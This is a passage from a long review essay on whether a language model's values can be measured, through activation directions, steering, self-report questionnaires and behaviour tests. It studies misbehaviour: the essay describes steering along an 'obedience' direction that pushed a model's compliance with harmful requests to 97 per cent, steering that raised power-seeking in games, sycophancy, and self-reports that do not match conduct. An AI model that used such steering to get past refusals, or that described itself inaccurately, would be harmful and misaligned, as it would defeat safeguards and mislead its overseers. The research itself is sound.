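A cleaner experiment would delete every mention of privacy from a model's reasoning about the mailing list, let the model continue from there, and compare the new list with the original. A control would delete a passage of the same length on another subject. If, without the mentions of privacy, the model still left out the customers who had asked not to be contacted, those mentions were not needed, though privacy might still have shaped the choice without appearing in the text.

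## The case that strength lies in the model's internal representations

A value can shape what a model does without appearing in anything the model writes, in which case it must work through the model's activations. If researchers could read from those activations how active the value of privacy is while a model builds the mailing list, they would not have to ask the model about its values or wait for it to mention them. The nearest equivalent in people is the link in memory that Fazio describes.

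### How researchers find, read and use a value direction

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which is 3,584 numbers long in Qwen2.5 7B. A value direction is a list of the same length that describes how the hidden state tends to differ when the model expresses a particular value.

A simple way to find a direction is to compare averages. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations that touched on values. Each model answered them, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value, such as benevolence, and those that did not. The direction is the difference between the two groups:

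v = mean of h (value expressed) − mean of h (value not expressed)

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of an answer. Averaging over many answers cancels most of what is specific to one topic, so the remainder should be what the expressing answers share.

To read how strongly a new text activates the value, researchers project its hidden state onto the direction:

s = (v · h) / |v|

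The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 6) for answers that express privacy and (1, 2) for the rest. The direction is then the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The average reading is 7.2 for answers that express privacy and 2.2 for the others. A new answer with a hidden state of (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0, so it looks like one that does not express privacy.

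To use the direction, which researchers call steering, they add a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model is working:

h′ = h + α·v

With α = 1, the hidden state in the example moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), and its reading rises from 2.0 to 7.0. The network continues its computation from the altered state, and researchers check whether the answer has changed.

A trained probe can also supply the direction. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score every word in a set of short texts from 0 to 6 for its relevance to a value such as curiosity. They then trained a probe to predict those scores from a model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, and the list of weights is the direction.

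The two methods can give different directions, and a direction that detects a value well is not always the best one for changing it. Han and colleagues trained probes that detected values almost perfectly (an F1 of about 0.95). Pushing Qwen2.5 7B along the probes' directions raised its scores on a values questionnaire by 1.72 points on a six-point scale, while pushing it along the difference between averages raised them by 2.41.

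### Three claims about a direction

Research on value directions supports claims of three kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- A value can be decoded if researchers can tell from the activations whether a text involves it.
- A value can be steered if pushing the activations along its direction changes what the model answers or does.
- A value's natural level predicts behaviour if the model's own reading on the direction, without any push, indicates how it will act.

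A direction in a model's internal representations measures the strength of a value only if its natural level predicts behaviour. Decoding a value shows that the network holds information about it, but a model needs that information just to follow a novel about a thief, whatever its own values. For example, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, projected Reddit posts onto directions for concerns such as care and loyalty in 14 models, and found that the models distinguished these concerns much as human judges do. A high reading for loyalty shows that a post is about loyalty, not that the model values it.

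Steering also shows that the network uses the information. But if a push towards honesty makes a model more honest, the result does not show how honest the model was before.

### What happens when researchers push

Han and colleagues compared two directions for each value. They took the intrinsic direction from answers a model gave without instructions, and the prompted direction from answers it gave after a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation". The intrinsic direction is the better candidate for a strength measure because it comes from what the model does by default.

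Pushing Qwen2.5 7B along the intrinsic direction raised its scores on the English questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points across ten values, and pushing it along the prompted direction raised them by 2.44. When Han and colleagues removed from each direction the part that overlapped with the other, the intrinsic remainder raised scores by only 0.23 points and the prompted remainder by 1.31. Most of the intrinsic direction's effect on the questionnaire therefore came from the shared part. In free-form answers, the two remainders had about the same effect (0.57 and 0.52 on a ten-point scale).

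Questionnaires record what a model says, so to test something closer to conduct, Han and colleagues steered the same model on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that measures how much a player seeks power and breaks ethical rules. The table shows the change from the unsteered model.

| Direction | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
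| Power, intrinsic | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, intrinsic | −3.2% | −9.8% |

Every change was as expected, and the games have little in common with the chatbot messages used to find the value directions. This is good evidence that the directions affect choices, but the effects are modest and come from one small model and two of the ten values.

The size of the push also matters. For this model, Han and colleagues chose α = 4 as their standard setting, the largest push that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. That push is four times the average difference between answers that express a value and answers that don't, so it may put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. A value could have a large effect at that level and almost none within its normal range.

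The size of the steering effect cannot be used to measure strength either. Across several models, the higher a model's score on a value before steering, the less steering raised it (r = −.66 for intrinsic directions and −.74 for prompted ones). This is partly because a score near the top of a six-point scale has little room to rise. Ranking a model's values by how far steering moved them would therefore tend to put the ones it already endorsed most at the bottom.

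*BACH-V* tested whether pushing a model's activations along a value's direction affects abstract judgments and concrete choices in the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained probes for ten values in six open models, using only abstract descriptions. The probes also identified the right values in stories about concrete events, such as children spending hours deciphering a hidden diary, and in written reasoning about decisions. Pushing along a probe's direction changed which of two actions a model chose and whether it judged an event relevant to the value. But when the model judged abstract descriptions, the average probability of "relevant" stayed at about 50 per cent however hard the researchers pushed.

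Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the network. Their data allow a simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge. Steering mostly changes answers a model is unsure of, and the models were already nearly certain whether each abstract description was relevant. The researchers had removed near-certain cases from the stories and choices but kept them in the abstract test. The difference between the abstract and concrete results may therefore come from how certain the models were before steering.

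That selection limits what the result shows about strength, because a firm value should produce choices the model makes with near certainty. The abstract questions also asked whether a passage was about equality or courage, not whether the model cared about either. The result does not show that a model's stated values stay fixed while its choices change, and Han and colleagues' questionnaire results suggest that both can change.

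### Whether the direction stands for the value

A reading on the privacy direction can measure how strongly a model values privacy only if the direction corresponds to privacy and not to something that usually accompanies it. Prompted directions partly fail this test. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite).

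The common element appears to be obedience. When Han and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along it and gave the model harmful requests, with a system prompt that encouraged compliance, the success rate on one set rose from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent. A reading on a prompted direction would therefore mix how much a model values something with how readily it follows instructions.

Another check is whether the directions for different values relate to one another as the values do. Schwartz's theory, the source of the ten values in the questionnaire, arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If the directions match the circle, those for two values k steps apart should have a similarity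 of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlations between these predictions and the similarities measured in Qwen3.5 9B.

| How the researchers obtained the directions | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| From differences in activations (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| By training the direction to change answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
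| Raw activations, for comparison | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Directions that researchers had trained to change answers steered the target value about as well as the other directions, but their arrangement was almost unrelated to the one the theory predicts. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the value, because the direction may only be a shortcut to the desired answer. Directions from differences in activations also had more orderly side effects. Steering a model towards one value tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

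The fit with the theory is easy to overrate. A model that merely split the 20 values into two opposing halves of the circle would have a linear correlation with the theory of about 0.55, slightly above the best method's 0.51. Han and colleagues' analysis gives some reason to think there is more structure than a two-way split. When they mapped the parts that intrinsic and prompted directions share, two axes accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation, and the four broad groups of values fell roughly where the theory puts them.

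The drop after instruction tuning is awkward for anyone who wants to use directions in practice, because companies deploy the tuned models. The drop could mean that post-training blurs the values, or that a tuned model organises its values differently from people. The second explanation would not be evidence of how firmly the model holds them.

### Moral content, norms in general, or the word "morally"

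Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested a more basic worry. A network component that affects how a model completes a phrase such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to moral content, but it might equally respond to any judgment of conduct, including one about manners or prudence, or just to the word "morally".

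To separate these, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one, and one etiquette pair contrasts greeting a party's host with avoiding the host. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste and evidence, and some described a thing or a situation without judging anyone. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally".

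The researchers had already searched 14 open models for attention heads that affect moral answers. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. The method was to run the model on the worse phrase, copy in one head's output from the run on the better phrase, and record how far the answer moved. A head's share is its effect divided by the total over all heads:

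share = |effect of this head| / sum of |effects of all heads|

In the original search, the ten chosen heads carried 1.3 to 2.1 times as large a share on moral pairs as on neutral ones in 13 of the 14 models, which would have been enough to call them moral heads. On the new pairs, the ratio of their share for moral judgments to their share for other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads took away a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better phrase, but they contribute to judgments in general, whether of a theft or a rude remark.

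Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are components that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 1B, the features that set moral prompts apart had an average activation of 0.150 on those prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. The average rose to 0.096 when the neutral prompts ended in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when the moral prompts ended in "typically", so the features had mostly detected the word "morally".

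The models represent which standard applies. When asked which standard applied to a pair, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. Removing the direction that carries moral content weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested this way. So these models have a specifically moral representation, but it contributes little to their verdicts.

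The other studies are partly protected against these confusions. In *BACH-V*, every abstract sentence about a value had to contain its name, so a probe could have learned only the word, but the probes also worked on stories that never mention the name, such as the one about the diary. Each probe also responded more to its own value than to the other nine. Han and colleagues found that neurons specific to the intrinsic direction for achievement responded to mentions of effort and of overcoming setbacks, whereas neurons specific to prompted directions responded more to keywords. General approval is harder to rule out. Power and Benevolence had opposite effects in the adventure games, but a single direction running from bad to good could produce the same pattern.

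### Predicting the effects of training

A direction can also be useful before a model has the value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each training run changed the model's choices in scenarios where two values conflict. For example, if training on honesty raised the share of conflicts in which a model acted fairly from 60 to 80 per cent, the effect on fairness was 0.5, because training had closed half of the gap to 100 per cent.

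They then asked whether the similarity of two values predicts how far training on one carries over to the other. The model's activations predicted this much better than written descriptions of the values did. Similarity between descriptions, the basis of several existing classifications, correlated with the measured effects at only 0.05. Adding examples of behaviour raised the correlation, and the best methods that used activations, recorded while the model applied each value, reached 0.45.

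In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues drew 64 sets of six values and trained a separate copy of Qwen3 8B on each set. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its directions:

coherence = (1/15) × sum of cos(v(i), v(j)) over the 15 pairs of values

To test robustness, they inserted a reply that violated the trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and followed it with a neutral message from the user. A robust model went back to acting on its values. Models trained on more coherent sets of values tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (p = 0.0005). When coherence was measured from written descriptions, the correlation was only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

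This is the strongest result in favour of an internal measure of strength, because a number computed from activations predicted how well a set of values held up in behaviour. It fits the network account of human attitudes, in which densely connected attitudes are harder to change. But coherence may simply reflect how much relevant practice the model got. If six values call for much the same conduct, the model gets six sets of examples of that conduct, whereas with six unrelated values it gets one set for each. A comparison in which every copy of the model saw the same number of examples of each kind of conduct would help to settle this.

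The correlation also leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in the robustness rankings unexplained. Coherence describes how the directions relate to one another, not how far the model's activations lie along any of them. A company could use it to rank whole sets of values, but not to find out whether the model it has chosen holds privacy more firmly than helpfulness.

### Whether the natural level predicts behaviour

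None of these six studies compared a model's unsteered reading on a value direction with what the model then did. Their evidence on values covers decoding and steering, as well as coherence, which is a step towards predicting behaviour. The closest test of unsteered readings concerns facts. Sturgeon and colleagues found a weak link between probe readings and the claims a model in character would defend.

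Researchers could easily run a test for values on an open model. The most important precaution would be to take the reading while the model is processing the request, before it has written anything. Once the model has written that it left out the customers who opted out, a high reading for privacy would only reflect that sentence. Comparisons would also have to use the same requests, because a message that mentions a data leak will raise the privacy reading in any model.

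Different directions also have different scales, so a reading of 5 for privacy and 3 for honesty does not mean that privacy is stronger. One remedy is to place each reading between the two averages that defined the direction:

level = (s − s0) / (s1 − s0)

Here s1 is the average reading for answers that express the value, and s0 is the average for answers that do not. In the two-number example, a reading of 2.0 gives a level of −0.04. A level of 1 would match a typical answer that expresses privacy.

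How active a value is at one moment may be the wrong quantity, even if measured well, because it resembles accessibility more than certainty or resistance. The smallest amount of steering that reverses a choice would be a closer match to firmness. The *BACH-V* results suggest that this amount varies, since steering mostly changed the choices that were in doubt. If strength lies in the representations, a model that needs more steering before it gives up a customer's data in a story should also be more likely to protect that data in a real task.

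## The case that consistent answers do not measure attitude strength

Most proposed measures of attitude strength test whether a model's answer stays the same across wordings, through an argument or after more training. Sceptics hold that this consistency is poor evidence of any attitude, let alone a strong one, because a language model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to how much it favours anything. If they are right, a model that puts privacy first in fifty wordings of a question may be no more likely than another model to leave opted-out customers off a mailing list.

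### People who answer without an opinion

Pollsters had a similar problem with people. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans who had been interviewed about the same issues several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and answered more or less at random because they were asked. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

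Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private firms in areas such as housing and electricity, looked almost exactly as if some people held fixed opinions and everyone else tossed a coin. But someone tossing a coin takes the same side in three interviews a quarter of the time, so some of the people with consistent answers had no opinion either. Converse could estimate how many such people there were but could not identify them.

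Consistency is therefore evidence of an attitude only if people without one would be inconsistent. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

evidence = P(same answer every time | attitude) / P(same answer every time | no attitude)

If people with a real opinion always repeat it, and people without one give the same answer in three interviews 25% of the time, then three matching answers multiply the odds of a real opinion by 1/0.25 = 4. If both groups were equally likely to give matching answers, consistency would provide no evidence. People without an opinion tend to change their answer eventually, but a language model without one may not, because its parameters stay the same between conversations.

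*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses interviews from the same years as Converse's and rejects his claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, partly because changes in a person's answers over time do not necessarily show that the attitude is absent. This objection does not make consistent answers better evidence of attitude strength.

### Where a model's consistency can come from

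Some post-training conversations show an assistant calling itself honest and careful. After enough of these examples, a model may describe itself that way however a researcher phrases the question. Training may teach this without teaching the model to admit a mistake in a report, which is a different skill. A researcher can check by changing only the self-description, for instance with a prompt that assigns a cautious character, and seeing whether the model then takes fewer risks. If the model rates itself as much more cautious but makes the same choices, the ratings do not measure what determines the choices.

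A low temperature can also produce consistency. Suppose a model is asked whether privacy should come first, and its score for "yes" is only 0.1 higher than its score for "no". At a temperature of 1, ten answers would all be the same only about once in 460 attempts, but at a temperature of zero they always would be. Thirty runs of one prompt at zero are in effect one observation. Sampling at a temperature of 1, or reading the token probabilities, would show that the preference is weak.

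A model that always picks the first option also seems to have a preference until the researcher swaps the order. A tendency to agree with any statement can look like a firm value in the same way. Suppose a model gives both "I put privacy first" and "I put convenience before privacy" a 4 on a five-point scale. A questionnaire with only statements like the first would record a steady 4 for privacy. If the researcher includes the second statement and reverses its score, its 4 becomes a 2 and the average falls to 3, the neutral midpoint. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier work that found this kind of bias in three models, at up to 1.5 points.

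Finally, a model may reproduce a coherent profile from memory, because its training data can include published psychology questionnaires along with their scoring keys and typical results. Researchers can address this by writing new questions about things that no published test covers. They can also ask each question in a fresh conversation, since models may detect that they are being tested. Contreras cites a study in which answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scale, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as models answered more questions.

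### Changing only the layout

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much layout alone changes models' answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys at a temperature of zero. The answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the models replied with either a number or the text of the option.

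For comparison, the average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the layout often shifted a model's answers by more than that. One researcher could therefore find that a model's views resembled one country's, while another who reversed the options could find that they resembled a different country's. Both could get the same result each time they repeated their surveys.

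In a second test, the models compared 600 pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had made each pair by rewriting one letter in two versions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three.

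Preferences about power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, hardly changed under any variation in method. This stability could reflect a firm preference, but a model that did not distinguish between the letters would also give the same neutral rating every time. A stability score has to be read together with the direction of the answer to tell conviction from indifference.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that had one. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers in response to the format.

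It is not obvious which format is the better guide to the model's behaviour, as with the neutral options that Mahajan and colleagues added. But a researcher who had used only one format would have found an orderly pattern and could have mistaken it for a firm attitude. Khan and colleagues do not reject such surveys altogether, and they accept that preferences may be stable in particular cases.

### Judgments people build on the spot

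Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, goes further than Converse. He argues that people do not have enduring attitudes to report, but form an evaluation when they need one, from whatever information comes to mind. Two answers match when they rest on similar information, perhaps because the situation is the same or because the same few facts always come to mind. On this account, stable answers are evidence of similar information, and explaining them does not require a stored attitude.

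The account fits language models well, since a model computes every answer afresh from its parameters and context. Rewording a question changes little of the context, so the answer usually stays the same. A task gives the model a very different context, with files, deadlines and instructions. In Schwarz's example, a person answering a survey about Volvos thinks of fewer features of the car than someone deciding whether to buy one. The survey answer could be stable and still predict the purchase poorly.

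Schwarz also gives a reason to doubt that strong attitudes can be identified by their resistance to changes in the question. In people, strong attitudes resist persuasion better than weak ones. But he quotes a 1992 review which reported that the hypothesis that question context affects weak attitudes more than strong ones "has clearly been disconfirmed". His explanation is that people scrutinise an argument from someone else but treat the ideas that earlier questions bring to mind as their own thoughts.

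This seems to conflict with the results on models' economic choices, where position mattered most when two options were close in value. But an earlier question can bring new considerations to mind, which swapping the options' positions does not do. Swapping positions may therefore still be a reasonable test of a model's firmness, but the research on people gives no reason to expect firm values to be unaffected by changes in the surrounding conversation.

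Some psychologists hoped to avoid context effects by using timed tests that leave no opportunity to deliberate, but the results of those tests also depended on context. In one experiment, the same Black faces produced more negative automatic responses when shown against a picture of a street than against one of a church. Token probabilities and value directions might seem to avoid context effects in language models, because they appear to bypass what a model chooses to write. On Schwarz's view, these measures should also change with context.

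Schwarz believes that no experiment can settle whether people store attitudes or construct them, and he argues for construction because it is the simpler account. In his view, answers can still predict behaviour if the question and the act bring the same considerations to mind. The match between the two situations then explains the prediction, and attitude strength adds nothing to the explanation.

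### Steady self-reports compared with behaviour

On the sceptical view, a model can describe itself very consistently and still act differently. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), six open models completed questionnaires on personality and self-regulation before and after post-training. Each model answered every question 27 times, under different system prompts and temperatures. Post-training reduced the variability of the answers by 40 per cent on the personality questionnaire and 45 per cent on the self-regulation questionnaire. After post-training, the models also described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, as one would expect if they had learned a pleasant way to talk about themselves.

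Twelve post-trained models then did five tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others would lose them. In a test of sycophancy, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw the question again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent ran in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human pattern reliably more often than chance, at 82 per cent.

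These figures don't show that steady self-reports are useless, because the analysis looked for links within each model across its repeated answers. A model that described itself as cautious every time and played cautiously every time would show no link, because neither its answers nor its play would vary. The scoring also used the human pattern as its standard, so a model with a reliable link in the opposite direction would count as a failure.

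A further experiment created the variation that was missing. The researchers gave the models an agreeable persona, using three prompting methods, and tested whether the models' responses revealed which ones had it. Self-rated agreeableness did so clearly, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, while sycophantic behaviour gave coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. A self-controlled persona also changed the self-ratings but did not significantly change risk-taking in the card game. The self-reports therefore did badly on this check for trained self-description. However, a persona prompt is a much lighter intervention than post-training, which may still have changed both the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour.

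Taubenfeld and colleagues matched statements and situations more closely. They reworded 155 questionnaire statements as advice, so that a claim about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so. They kept only situations that three annotators agreed were a fair test of the statement. When the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 situations, the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 per cent, which shows that the annotators were paying attention.

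The comparison of advice with self-reports used situations in which fewer than 70 per cent of people preferred the same action, so that models could not simply follow an obvious norm. Every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two scales are not comparable. Someone may believe that people should generally think before they act and still favour the quick choice in 55 per cent of dilemmas that were written to be hard.

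Two other comparisons give stronger evidence against self-reports. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not rank higher on it in their advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested, within each model, whether advice was more likely to follow the statements the model agreed with most. The relation was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement went with less support in the advice. The researchers interpret these negative results as a sign that there is no dependable relation, rather than a stable reversed one.

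### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things for language models, so Contreras wrote 300 items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model, each time in a new conversation. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five traits. The scores were very steady, with a correlation of at least .965 between runs.

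Behaviour was measured from each model's answers to 20 ordinary user requests, each asked five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models judged all of them.

| Trait | What a high scorer claims to do | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with model judges |
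|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .47 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgment | −.10 | .31 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .62 | .63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | .10 | .50 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | .40 | .31 | .53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noise in the ratings limits how high any correlation can go:

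ceiling = √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of human ratings)

The self-reports were almost perfectly reliable, so for verbosity the ceiling on their correlation with people's ratings is about √.31, or .56. The observed correlation of .40 is about 71 per cent of that. For guardedness the ceiling is about .79, but the correlation was slightly negative. People saw clear differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' self-ratings did not reflect them. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded.

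Even verbosity is an uncertain exception, with a confidence interval from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). It seems to have tracked people's impression of unrequested extras instead.

The instrument also included items in which models chose between actions in a scenario. These items targeted the same tendencies as the direct statements, but the 25 models' rankings on the two sets were unrelated (average correlation −.067). Steadiness in one format did not carry over to the other, even though both are self-reports.

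For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was significant (p = .04), though Contreras did not correct for multiple tests and calls the pattern suggestive. Many studies of the gap between stated and enacted values also use language models to score behaviour. If judges and the models they rate share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, these studies may make self-reports look more accurate than they are.

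### How much the evidence rules out

Broad self-reports are weak predictors of behaviour in people too. Schwarz cites a 1969 review in which correlations between people's attitudes and their behaviour were rarely above .30, and later meta-analyses that found about .40 once researchers took moderators into account. A correlation of .30 in models would therefore be unremarkable. But the average in Contreras's study was well below that, and after correction for noise the correlations for every trait except verbosity lay between −.18 and .26. The comparison is limited, because 20 requests cover little of what users ask and a broad trait matches any one request only loosely.

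The more important reply for attitude strength is that a low average can hide a few good predictors. Suppose a model rates itself on 100 statements. Its ratings on 20 of them are firm and correlate at .50 with its behaviour, while the other 80 are shaky and predict nothing. The average correlation is .10, close to what Contreras found, even though the firm ratings do predict behaviour. None of these three studies compared firm self-reports with shaky ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues came closest, but they compared statements by how strongly a model agreed, not by whether its agreement held when the wording or option order changed.

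Their situations could support the missing comparison, because each one is matched to a particular statement. Researchers would only have to repeat the self-ratings with different wordings and option orders to find the steadiest ones. Contreras's data already include 30 answers from every model to every item, but his behaviour ratings cover the five traits, not individual items.

Sceptics would not expect the firmest statements to predict behaviour much better, because training in self-description may have shaped these statements most heavily. Contreras suggests this explanation for guardedness. Developers may care more about caution than about length, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. The firmest self-reports would then be the least connected with conduct. They would be the most connected if the same training had also rewarded careful conduct, as it did when OpenAI's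 researchers rewarded beneficial traits in realistic conversations.

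## Whether statement and action share a source or only a conversation

If the training that teaches a model to call itself careful also makes it careful, its statements and actions have a common cause and should agree even when its earlier statements aren't in its context. But they can also agree because the model's earlier replies influence its later ones, which reveals little about its values. An assistant that has just written that it puts privacy first may exclude opted-out customers from a mailing list partly because that sentence is still in its context. Researchers call this context priming.

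The difference matters to a company because it tests a model in one conversation and its customers use the model in others. To separate the two explanations, researchers can ask for the statement in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another. Any agreement that remains must come from something both conversations share, such as the model's parameters or its system prompt. If the agreement disappears, the model was following its own text, and it hardly matters how firmly it held the value beforehand.

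Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison with their 11 models.

### Questions as specific as the behaviour

Most of the questionnaires that failed to predict models' behaviour asked about broad traits or attitudes, but in people a question predicts behaviour best when it is as specific as the behaviour itself. A well-matched question includes the behaviour's target, action, context and time. "Do you value privacy?" includes little more than a target, while asking a model whether it intends to leave opted-out customers off the list it is about to build includes all four. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research on people in which intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47, while broad personality traits rarely correlate above .20.

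Specific questions have a drawback, though. The question about the mailing list also reminds the model that some customers opted out. If the task follows in the same conversation, that reminder may influence what the model does, and any improvement in prediction may be partly due to it.

The study compared a broad questionnaire, the Big Five inventory, with a more specific one based on the theory of planned behaviour. The Big Five measures traits such as openness and agreeableness. The theory of planned behaviour holds that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others and how much control they think they have. In the specific questionnaire, each model rated statements about following a particular policy in a particular task, with two contrasting policies per task.

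| Task | What the model did | Policies it rated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Answered 52 moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with a user giving the opposite answer | Independent judgment; deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answered 30 factual questions, rated its confidence, then rated it again | Calibrated confidence; keeping confidence stable |
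| Implicit bias | Sorted words such as "love" and "violence" under labels such as "Black" and "White" | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting |

"Honesty" here means reporting confidence accurately, not refraining from lying. The prompts included no instruction for the models to act in line with their answers.

Each correlation used about 54 observations, from 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt, with two policies per task. Each observation paired the model's rating of a policy with a score for how well its behaviour fitted that policy.

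### One conversation or two

When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation was .40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the three tasks under deliberate control. The Big Five did no better than .07 on any of them. Only three of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those three was in the direction that research on people predicts.

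The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The last two columns of the table show how closely a model's self-reports matched between the two set-ups, and how closely its behaviour did.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, one conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
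|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

With the questionnaire out of view, the link for honesty mostly remained, but the link for sycophancy disappeared. Only two of the 11 models kept a positive link overall. The link fell slightly in Claude 4.5 Haiku, from .75 to .65, and fell most in Qwen3 235B, from .72 to −.14. It rose in Llama 3.3 70B, from .38 to .66, so having the questionnaire in view can weaken the link as well as create it.

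Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that statement and action have a common cause for honesty and implicit bias, but that priming links them for sycophancy. The evidence for a common cause is weaker than the averages suggest. When statement and action were measured in separate conversations, three models had correlations of .86 to .97 on honesty, while seven were at .15 or below. The paper attributes the link that remains across separate conversations to differences between models, but its regression finds the link within models (a coefficient of .44) and none between them (−.07).

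The scoring also makes the 54 observations less informative. In a separate conversation the model never sees the policy it rated, so the policy can't affect its behaviour. Suppose a model rates unbiased sorting 7 and intuitive sorting 4, then sorts words in the same stereotyped way every time. Its behaviour fits the first policy badly and the second one well, so the correlation is strongly negative even though the behaviour never changed. This would explain much of the −.66 for implicit bias, which the researchers interpret as showing that models trained to disavow bias still have biased associations. When they compared how a model's ratings and raw behaviour shifted between the two policies in a shared conversation, the correlation was slightly positive (.16).

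The model in this example contradicts itself, because it prefers one policy and acts on the other, but this is one contradiction counted 27 times. The honesty correlations similarly count one match many times. A model that prefers calibrated confidence and happens to behave that way by default will score close to 1, which shows only that one statement matched one habit.

### A steady statement about an unsteady behaviour

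The sycophancy result fits least well with the idea that firm statements guide action. Models gave fairly similar answers about deferring to users in both set-ups (.59), but their behavior in one set-up was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02). Someone who measured only how stable the self-reports were would have had some reason to trust them.

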